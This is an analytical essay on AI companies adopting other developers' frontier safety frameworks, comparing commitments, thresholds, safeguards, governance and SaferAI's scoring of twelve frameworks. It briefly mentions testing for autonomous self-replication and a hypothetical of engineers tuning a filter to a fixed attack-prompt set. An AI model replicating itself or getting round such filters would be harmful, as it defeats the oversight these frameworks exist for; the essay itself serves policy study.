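# Adopting Other Developers' AI Safety Frameworks in Form but Not in Purpose

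## What a safety framework is meant to do

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. For example, a model might help someone with little training build a biological weapon, or help a criminal group break into a power grid. Companies give these documents various names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework) and the texts differ a good deal, but most contain if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will have a stated safeguard in place before it continues work or release.

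Many organisations that now have a safety framework took its form from a source developer, meaning whoever first wrote the framework, template or checklist. Some did so by choice, some because they had signed a pledge, and some because a law now requires such a document. An organisation that takes over someone else's framework, whole or in part, is an adopter. The important question is whether the adopter also achieves the framework's purpose, which can't be judged without knowing what that purpose was.

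### Where the frameworks came from

The idea comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models, or building more capable ones, until those protections improve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy that same month, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own before the end of the year.

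At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. Four more have joined since, though not every signatory has produced one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published frameworks as of December 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. (IBM and Samsung have published similar documents, which METR mentions but does not analyse.) The first edition, in August 2024, covered three, so most of these companies could consult earlier frameworks when they wrote their own. METR stresses that no two are alike, and "adopting" here usually means taking over a structure and some of its parts, and seldom means copying page by page.

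### The parts of a framework

In 2023 METR wanted a developer to answer five questions: which observations would show that it is unsafe to keep scaling, which protections would contain the danger, how the developer will catch the warning signs early, whether it will pause if the dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections do, and how anyone else can tell whether it is keeping its commitments. Two years later METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements.

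| Element | What the company settles in it | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of dangerous ability at which new safeguards become necessary | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How to keep thieves away from the files that make up the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How to keep users from misusing a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When to withhold a model | 9 |
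| Halting development | When to stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How to get a model to show everything it can do under test | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When to test and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Who decides and who checks | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy itself may change | 12 |

METR counted whether each element is present, not whether it is binding. For example, xAI is among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but it wrote of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". This is discretionary language, meaning wording that leaves a company free not to act. The companies revise these texts often, and the wording described here comes from the versions METR compared in December 2025.

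Developers deliberately limit their frameworks to a few risks. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives four criteria for including a risk. The model must add to the danger already posed by existing tools such as search engines. The harm must also be very large, have a credible path to occurring, and be either rapid or irreversible. Frameworks usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

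For each risk, the company then sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Frontier Model Forum separates such thresholds from a later judgement that many companies also make about whether a model that has crossed the threshold is safe enough to release or train further with safeguards in place. This later judgement is the weak part of the process. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the field has no clear method for deciding what level of risk is acceptable or for linking capabilities to that level, so companies often leave the real threshold implicit in the response they choose.

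Testing for a capability is hard because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look incapable of fulfilling them. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions without the training that makes a model refuse, and OpenAI committed to giving the model the best tools available at the time. Microsoft also committed to a first-stage assessment at least every six months, while Naver aimed for an assessment every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.

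A framework needs both deployment safeguards and security to protect the model's weights from theft. Deployment safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse, keep ordinary users from getting at a dangerous ability. They don't help once somebody has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. The framework of G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, requires the company to restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security.

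Somebody also has to apply the rule. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the policy works, and gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously. It also promised a roughly yearly procedural audit, in which an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not judge whether they made anything safer.

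METR showed in 2023 how the parts fit together, using the example of biological weapons. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. Its developer would then need a reliable way to keep all users, inside and outside the company, from getting that help, and security good enough to keep any malicious actor from stealing the weights. If the developer can't reliably prevent users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is inadequate, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

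A test result has to change what the company does next. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a concrete trigger keeps a company from spending money on safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, and from putting off safeguards until those abilities have arrived. Even the exception METR allowed requires the developer to act. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other developers' progress was even more dangerous and it had tried everything else, but it would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

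Documentation templates and checklists are simpler documents that raise the same question of form and purpose. A documentation template has fixed headings under which an AI team describes a model or a dataset. The best known, the model card, has headings for intended uses, test results and limitations. Filling it in should inform later users and make the team look into things it would otherwise have ignored. A checklist is a list of steps that people confirm at a set moment, as surgical teams do before the first incision. If it works, it is because someone stops and looks, or speaks up, while there is still time to correct a mistake.

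### One commitment, taken apart

In a hypothetical example, a company recruits 200 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a pathogen. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the company's model. Under the company's framework, if the model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, a filter must block 99% of a set of 1,000 attack prompts before release, and a named officer must sign that it does. The company must then repeat the test every six months.

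Suppose instead that 10 of the novices without the model succeed and 31 of those with it, so the rule takes effect. The engineers' first filter blocks 940 of the attack prompts and lets 60 through, when the rule allows only 10, so the officer does not sign. The launch slips by three weeks, and the next filter blocks 993. Without the rule, the engineers would not have built this safeguard, or would have built it differently.

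If the rule had no number and applied when the model "significantly" raised the success rate, the trial would give the same result. But the product team could point out that more than two thirds of the novices failed even with the model, and that the task was easier than the real one. Both points are arguable, and the problem is that the argument would take place after the result was in and a launch date was set. If the product team won, the developer could skip the filter without breaking the rule.

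A number also means little without the test used to produce it. Had the company used 20 novices in each group, the same percentages would mean two successes without the model and six with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put six or more of those eight successes in the model's group about 12% of the time. If an adopter copies the 30% but runs a smaller or easier trial, the figure no longer means the same thing.

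If the rule keeps its numerical threshold but replaces the specific safeguard with "appropriate mitigations", crossing the threshold still triggers the rule, but the company decides what counts as appropriate. It could accept a filter that blocks 940 prompts, or one that blocks 600. The original rule allowed 10 attacks in a thousand to get through, while this version allows as many as the company finds acceptable at the time.

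Without the officer, the filter still falls short of the 99% threshold, but the result sits in a shared folder. The engineers assume the launch team has read it, and the launch team assumes the engineers would have complained. The release goes ahead because it doesn't need anyone's signature.

A missing retest takes longer to notice than any other missing part of a framework. Suppose a different model gets 18% of the novices through the trial in January, and the developer is right to sell it without a filter. By June, engineers have connected it to better tools and users have learned how to prompt it more effectively. A new trial would find that 35% get through, but no one runs one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recognised this problem. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, and Anthropic made six months of accumulated improvements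 of this kind a reason for a new assessment.

Each of these versions keeps the document's headings for thresholds, safeguards, governance and testing. METR's count of elements, which describes the policies without grading them, would probably be the same for each version.

### Three gaps

The deletions above are all examples of a text gap, in which the adopter's document lacks parts that made the source work. Comparing the two documents is enough to find one. In a conduct gap, the document contains the step but nobody carries it out as written. For example, the adopter commits to a retest every six months, but nine months have passed without one. Finding a conduct gap requires records or people who were there, because the documents alone won't show it. In a results gap, people carry out the step but it does not reduce the risk it was meant to. For example, a filter blocks 993 of the 1,000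 prompts in a test set, but attackers use prompts that are not in the set.

The gaps can occur separately. A company whose document promises little may behave better than the document requires, and a company with a complete document may ignore it.

Organisational researchers have long used the term decoupling for the gap between what an organisation adopts and what it does. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this usual meaning, a gap between policy and practice, had hidden a second form, a gap between means and ends, which they thought was both more common and more consequential. In the second form, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. The conduct gap corresponds roughly to the first form and the results gap to the second. The correspondence is only rough because decoupling in the older sense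 suggests a policy adopted for show, while a conduct gap may result from nothing worse than a lack of staff. The text gap corresponds to neither form, since Bromley and Powell compared an organisation's policy with its own practice and ends, whereas adopting another developer's framework involves a second document.

They also warned that when it is unclear how means relate to ends, organisations that monitor and evaluate themselves become more complex internally, reform themselves endlessly and often divert resources from their core goals. They were writing about organisations in general, not AI, but the link between a filter and a prevented catastrophe is about as hard to see as any.

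In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) objected to using one label for both forms of decoupling. They argued that this creates confusion because a policy adopted for show is a matter of legitimacy, or what outsiders will accept, whereas an ineffective policy is a technical problem. The objection has force against the shared label, but not against the distinction. If anything, it is a reason to keep evidence of the two separate, since proof that a company ran its tests does not show that the tests made anyone safer.

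The remedies may even conflict. Wijen argued in a 2014 article on sustainability standards that stricter enforcement of compliance can make the goal harder to reach. With the invented filter, for example, the harder an inspector insists on 99% of a fixed set, the more reason the engineers may have to tune the filter to that set. Haack and Schoeneborn replied that this view is too static, because a company that makes a public promise it does not yet keep gives its critics something to hold it to, and may end up keeping it. If they are right, a conduct gap in the first year after adoption is weaker evidence of bad faith than the same gap in the fifth.

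There is little evidence about results in AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their own AI risk management. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Most would therefore not know if their controls were falling short, though the analysis does not prove that they were.

### Inferring the purpose

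To say that an adopted framework falls short of its source's purpose, one has to know what that purpose was. A purpose is not written into a document the way a threshold is, so it has to be inferred from the reasons given for it. METR gave several in 2023. The central one was to keep protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities. METR also wanted to help developers decide which protections to work on first, and to give the world practice for later regulation, which it did not think voluntary policies could replace. It also hoped to offer something that both supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could support. A framework may serve one of these aims and fail another. For example, a small company's policy could teach regulators a good deal even if it had never held back a model.

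Haack and Schoeneborn defend a view of organisations in which ends are "moving targets" that people often fit afterwards to the means they have. A company that turns out to be good at building filters may come to describe its framework as a policy about filters, and measured against that description it will have no gap. The best, though incomplete, protection is to take the purpose from the reasons the source gave when it published the framework, and to treat an adopter's later account of the purpose as evidence about the adopter.

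Some departures from the source framework still serve its purpose. METR offered guidance on much simpler policies for developers that are not pushing the frontier, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that methods will vary with how a company builds and deploys its models. G42 presumes that a model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public tests than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be safely below it. This avoids an expensive study and still establishes that the model is below the threshold, provided the public tests track the danger. G42 also said that it may test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which a developer working in English has little reason to include in its framework.

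An adopter cannot drop a practice's core components, the parts without which the practice stops working. Magic, a company that builds coding models, put off its full set of dangerous-capability tests until a model passed 50% on a public coding benchmark, and promised to halt development if the tests were not ready by then. The policy is much lighter than Anthropic's, but it keeps a numerical threshold and a condition for halting development. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote its framework mainly about risks to its customers, and METR found neither a capability threshold nor a rule for halting in it. That may be a sensible choice while Cohere's models are well behind the most capable ones, but the framework would not require anyone at the company to notice if they caught up.

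## Why organisations adopt frameworks written by others

Cohere published its framework to keep a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. The text of that pledge is in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish theirs. Cabral (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation* that G42 released its framework on 6 February. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published theirs within the same two weeks.

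A pledge with a deadline gives companies an incentive to have a document ready by that date. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but it takes a specialist to judge whether its thresholds are meaningful. A company with a month left and nothing written therefore has good reason to start from a framework that others have already accepted, and to spend little time on the parts that few readers will check.

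### Structures adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan gave the classic account of this behaviour in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many organisations take their departments, rules and job titles from their surroundings, where the law, public opinion and the professions treat these structures as the proper way to do things. This differed from the usual view at the time, which was that organisations have such structures because they help coordinate work. An organisation with the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money, staff and some protection from criticism, whether or not the structures improve its work.

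The expected structure eventually gets in the way of the work. It may cost too much, be too general for the case at hand, or conflict with another structure that outsiders expect. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually deal with this by decoupling. Managers keep the structure, leave the daily work to the people who do it, and avoid checking too closely whether the two match. They also describe their goals in terms that are easy to satisfy, so a hospital counts the patients it treats rather than the ones it cures. Nobody has to lie, because people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and they can keep assuming it as long as nobody inspects. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a policy team writing the framework and a product team releasing the models, without anyone checking the releases against the framework.

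Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it. It explains why an organisation might want a respectable structure, but not why so many adopt the same one. DiMaggio and Powell took up that question in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They described three ways organisations in a field become alike, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure comes from an organisation that the adopter depends on, such as a government or a large customer, and it rewards whatever that organisation checks. A bank that asks its AI suppliers whether they have a safety framework, and accepts "yes" as an answer, rewards them for having one. Governments can ask for more, and companies do respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, links a round of fuller frameworks from Anthropic,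 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines under American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice. Those companies were mostly revising their own frameworks, but the same deadlines give a newcomer a reason to adopt someone else's.

The mimetic route is imitation under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy more when they don't know which methods will achieve their goals, and to copy organisations that look successful. AI safety fits this well, since nobody can yet show that a given capability threshold is the right one. A small developer would have to defend a threshold it invented, but it can justify using Anthropic's by pointing to Anthropic. Imitation also spreads the respected company's guesses, so if ten developers copy a threshold that is too high, all ten will miss the same danger.

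Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who have the same training, go to the same meetings and hire the same advisers come to share a view of what a competent organisation does. In AI safety this circle is small. METR, which originated these policies, has written example drafts, though it calls them illustrative and not recommendations. It also offers to help developers who are considering a framework, on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its web page listing the published ones. One draft, METR (2025), draws on the EU Code and on METR's own comparison of existing frameworks. Shared advisers reward a text that other specialists will recognise as sound. They can also explain to the adopter why each part is there, which a downloaded document can't do.

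DiMaggio and Powell argued that practices can spread in these ways without any evidence that they work. They did not claim that such practices are useless.

### Borrowing to save work

An organisation may also copy a framework because it wants the protection one provides but lacks the resources to design its own. A developer with thirty employees is unlikely to have a biosecurity expert, but it can use what others have already worked out by reading a good template.

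METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. The developer first runs inexpensive public tests of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. If its model stays below a set score on every test, and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the developer treats the model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. Once a model reaches any of the scores, the developer must run a full capability evaluation on it, and on any later model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last model evaluated. The developer must also repeat the evaluation at least every six months, halt work if its safeguards are not ready, and hire an outside organisation each year to audit its compliance with the policy.

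METR's template gives a small company a lot of protection, but it leaves the hardest parts for the adopter to fill in: the scores, the definitions of the dangerous capabilities, the person responsible and the auditor. For a test on laboratory protocols, for example, METR lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for its GPT-4o, but leaves the developer's limit blank. The draft wording calls for limits significantly below the scores of the experts and the reference models. A developer that writes in 45% will begin serious testing early, while one that writes in 78% will begin only when its model is nearly as good as the experts, though their frameworks will look equally complete.

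The reference scores also date from 2024. If a developer adopts the template today and sets its limits by those scores, its model will probably already exceed them, so the heavier measures will apply from the first day. METR warns that these measures may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models, and suggests making them considerably more detailed. A small team that chose the template to save work would then have to add that detail itself.

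A sincere adopter can therefore end up with the same text as one that only wanted to meet a deadline. The difference should show in how each fills in the blanks and what each does when a model reaches one of the limits.

### Evidence from outside AI

Researchers have looked for these patterns in industries with longer records. In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), Westphal, Gulati and Shortell used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of practices in which staff collect data on what goes wrong in their work and then change how they do it. The programmes differed between hospitals, so the researchers could measure how closely each one followed the version that had become standard, and relate this to the hospital's efficiency and its legitimacy with outsiders.

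Hospitals that adopted early tended to fit the practices to their own problems and gained efficiency, while later adopters tended to take the standard package and gained legitimacy. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan would predict, and the sample is large. But nobody assigned hospitals to adopt early or late. The early ones may have had better managers, who would have saved money with any programme, or more waste that was easy to remove. The study shows that late adoption, the standard form and weak efficiency gains went together, but not that a late hospital would have done better if it had adapted the package.

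It also inferred motives largely from the timing and form of adoption. In *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009), Kennedy and Fiss returned to quality management in American hospitals, using data on why hospitals adopted it. They found that hospitals that wanted to look good also tended to want to perform better, and that the first motive did not replace the second as the practice spread. If AI companies are similar, evidence that a company wanted approval is not enough to show that it didn't want safety.

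King and Lenox examined a case closer to AI in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association had made membership conditional on adopting Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice. The programme had no outside inspectors in those years and no real penalty for members that ignored it. King and Lenox followed roughly 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government. They compared each firm's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

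Members improved more slowly than non-members, but because emissions were falling across the industry, a member could still truthfully report progress. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

This is good evidence that joining did not guarantee faster improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed anyone down, because firms chose whether to belong to the association and members were not typical of the industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation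 on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every hundred plants.

The same programme, with the same members and no inspectors, seems to have failed on pollution but worked on accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, an AI developer that adopts another developer's framework may try harder to protect its model's weights, its main asset, than to prevent misuse that harms strangers. This is a guess from one industry, and the statistical corrections behind both estimates rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

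Standards with outside auditors have a better record. Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, with similar ones that had not. The adopters went out of business far less often, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, the corresponding standard for environmental management, reduced their emissions more than uncertified facilities.

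Both results come from observational studies, and matching can't remove every difference between companies that seek a certificate and those that don't. Companies that seek ISO 9001 certification may simply be better managed. Still, the results show that a standard written by others can be more than decoration. The ISO standards give a company considerable freedom in how it meets them, but an outside auditor checks that it does. Responsible Care had no outside check when King and Lenox studied it.

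### Signatories without a framework

Like the early Responsible Care, the Seoul pledge had no penalty for breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the French risk-management organisation SaferAI, lists six signatories that had not published a framework despite committing to do so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

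In December 2025, METR still listed the same six organisations as having published no framework. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai). It did not cover the other four, so METR's list is the latest record for them.

The six companies that did not publish do not all seem to care less about the risks than the twelve that did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the risks of frontier AI. But Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No chief executive of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Location does not explain much either, since the Technology Innovation Institute is based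 in Abu Dhabi, like G42, and both companies signed at the original summit.

The theory also has trouble explaining the six signatories that published no framework. If a company can easily gain legitimacy from a document it doesn't intend to follow, every signatory should have published one. Either the approval was worth little to these companies or publishing is more burdensome than it looks, and possibly both. A Chinese developer's most important audience is its own government, which has not asked for a framework of this kind. Stelling and colleagues point out that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, which would make publishing them risky for a company that doubts it can keep them.

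A company without a public framework may have a private one. Mistral has signed the EU Code, under which signatories supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have written a document that outsiders can't read. Such a document could serve the purpose of a framework inside the company, but it would not fulfil the promise made at Seoul to publish one.

### How G42 wrote its framework

G42 is the clearest case of an AI developer writing its framework with outside help, because both G42 and SaferAI have said so. G42's summary describes the framework as built on industry best practices and "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". Its press release credits the two organisations with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". SaferAI's founder went further in a talk the following August, saying "we co-wrote" the framework (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of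 Practice*). SaferAI's own study describes its role more mildly, as contributing to the writing process. It is unclear from these accounts who wrote which part.

G42's framework follows a familiar pattern, with capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, four levels of deployment safeguards, four levels of security, and a governance board. It also includes a shortcut that lets G42 clear a model by comparing it with another organisation's. METR's template for smaller developers has a similar provision, which sometimes lets a developer rely on a comparison with a model that someone has already evaluated. METR advised G42 and wrote the template, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. It suggests how advisers can spread ideas between frameworks, although it doesn't establish which text came first.

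G42 also had more than one reason to want a respectable framework. It had signed at Seoul, and the Paris summit was four days away. In April 2024 Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and said the partnership came with binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about responsible AI development. A company in that position depends on foreign partners who must be able to defend the relationship. Nobody involved has said the framework was written for those partners' benefit. The same facts also fit a sincere wish to manage the risks, since hiring two specialist organisations would be a sensible first step.

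The press release slightly overstated what the framework covers. According to the release, the framework introduces clear thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks". But G42's summary lists autonomous operation only as a potential future addition, and METR's comparison includes only the biological and cyber thresholds. Meyer and Rowan would expect this kind of small error, since readers of a press release are unlikely to open the framework.

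Most of the practices in G42's framework did not yet exist when the company published it. Its plan allowed six months to set up governance structures and basic security, and another six to expand operational safeguards, test exercises and monitoring. Publishing a framework before its practices exist creates a conduct gap, but G42 announced the gap and set dates for closing it, so outsiders can ask whether it did.

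SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then graded it alongside eleven others, placing it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in their study. Even when graders are perfectly honest, an adviser will tend to write a framework that meets its own criteria, so the high rank is stronger evidence that G42 took SaferAI's advice than that the advice was good.

### Borrowing and resemblance

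For the other adopters there is usually no such record, only similar texts. The similarity can mean that one company copied another, that both used the same adviser, or that both were describing the same danger.

Frameworks may define biological risk in similar ways because they address the same problem. Magic's policy covers a model that helps a non-expert make a pandemic agent or helps an expert make a novel biological threat. G42's framework covers the same two cases, which it describes in terms of helping a beginner and enabling more damaging new weapons, and OpenAI's covers them in slightly different words. A model can increase the danger from biological weapons by letting more people build the known ones or by letting skilled people build new ones, so a competent team starting from nothing could arrive at the same two cases without copying.

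A rare technical term is better evidence of influence. One of the dangers Magic lists for testing is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles. Researchers at METR introduced the phrase in 2023, and someone at Magic had evidently read their work or talked to someone who had. The phrase shows an influence on Magic's vocabulary, but not where the rest of its policy came from.

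Resemblance doesn't show who borrowed from whom either. Magic uses a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to decide when to run its full dangerous-capability tests. METR's template for smaller developers also uses benchmarks that take little effort to run to decide when heavier testing begins, and LiveCodeBench is one of its examples. Magic published its policy in July 2024, and the template cites a paper from December of that year. If either borrowed from the other here, METR probably borrowed from Magic.

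Naver's rule for repeating its assessments combines a quarterly schedule with a threshold of a sixfold rise in performance. It resembles a rule in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Because Anthropic's rule came first and the pairing is unusual, Naver plausibly started from it. If so, Naver changed the number and also replaced a measure of what goes into a model with a measure of how well the model performs. Whether performance has risen sixfold also depends heavily on the test used. Naver may have had good reasons for the change, but its rule won't necessarily trigger a new assessment at the same point as Anthropic's.

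Cohere adopted a safety framework, as other developers had, but rejected much of the usual content. It explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the danger of models that act or replicate on their own, on the grounds that studies of these risks are limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. Cohere gave reasons for leaving out its peers' categories, so it evidently knew what their frameworks covered. It therefore fits only half of DiMaggio and Powell's prediction, because the pledge led it to have a framework like other developers but not to copy the content of theirs. Campos sees the same pattern across the industry. He describes companies as "cherry picking" practices, so that no developer is better than the rest on every count.

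In China, the pledge itself may have been borrowed. The people who drafted the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024 a Chinese think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, announced a set of AI Safety Commitments for Chinese industry. Its backers presented it as a domestic initiative, but the Carnegie Endowment found that its wording and promises were similar to those in the Seoul text, including tests for severe threats and openness about what models can and can't do. The prior contact and similar wording together make influence likely, but they don't prove it.

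The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises their commitments: risk management teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, more transparency and safety research. The summary does not include the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. If the Chinese text was based on the Seoul commitments, its drafters left out the promise that outsiders could most easily check.

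Chinese developers also have a domestic framework they could use as a model. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 with a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. METR has also offered an example framework in Simplified Chinese. By June 2026 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published their own frameworks, so there is no text from them to compare with either example.

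## What the adopted documents leave out

Finding a text gap requires comparing two documents, but most companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit did not copy any one source, so there is often no second document. Stelling and colleagues instead scored all twelve frameworks against a benchmark from older industries, and then against each other. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published at least four editions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, so readers can also compare editions to see what disappeared from one to the next.

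### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The benchmark comes from an earlier SaferAI paper, which adapts the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Stelling and colleagues divided it into 65 criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and how it governs the process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

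Every criterion has a checklist. To satisfy one criterion, a company must state the most risk it is willing to accept in each area. It could name a sum of money for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it won't tolerate. The graders chose one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it covers the matter in decent detail but leaves important gaps, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

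One researcher first scored the three more technical groups, and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for the twelve companies for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company that disagrees can see which sentence lowered its score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

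Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies, were also the first two to publish frameworks. The median score of the ten companies that published later is 17%, about half of what the first two scored. Omissions from the later frameworks probably explain part of that difference, though the later companies also differ from the first two in size, business and how dangerous their models are. Adopters can also inherit gaps from the original frameworks. A company that had copied Anthropic's framework word for word would have scored 34%, missing about two thirds of the available marks.

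Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated a second benchmark, called the peer ceiling. They took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated the total for a hypothetical company with all of those scores. For example, G42 scores 90% for having a management committee for AI risk, while OpenAI scores zero. OpenAI scores 90% for oversight by a board committee, while G42 scores at most 10%. If these were the only criteria and they counted equally, neither company could average more than 50%, but a company that adopted both practices would average 90%.

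Over all 65 criteria, the imaginary company scores 54%, three times the median of 18%. Each of its provisions comes from a document that some company has already published, so it is hard to argue that they can't be written. One company might not be able to carry them all out, though, and the researchers say they can't tell whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. The percentages measure how fully a document covers a subject. A company that went from 18% to 54% would have a much fuller document, but nobody knows how much safer its models would be.

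### Practices nobody copied and methods nobody has

The distance between the median and the peer ceiling varies a good deal between the four groups.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

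Most companies lack good governance provisions that already exist in other industries. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so an AI company can adopt them without inventing anything. Yet the median score is zero for both a management risk committee and an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because companies haven't adopted practices that are already available.

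The gaps in governance don't seem to come from a lack of money or size, since Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%) both score lower on governance than Naver (18%). Google presumably has many internal auditors, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention them, and an outsider can't tell whether they have any say over the release of a model.

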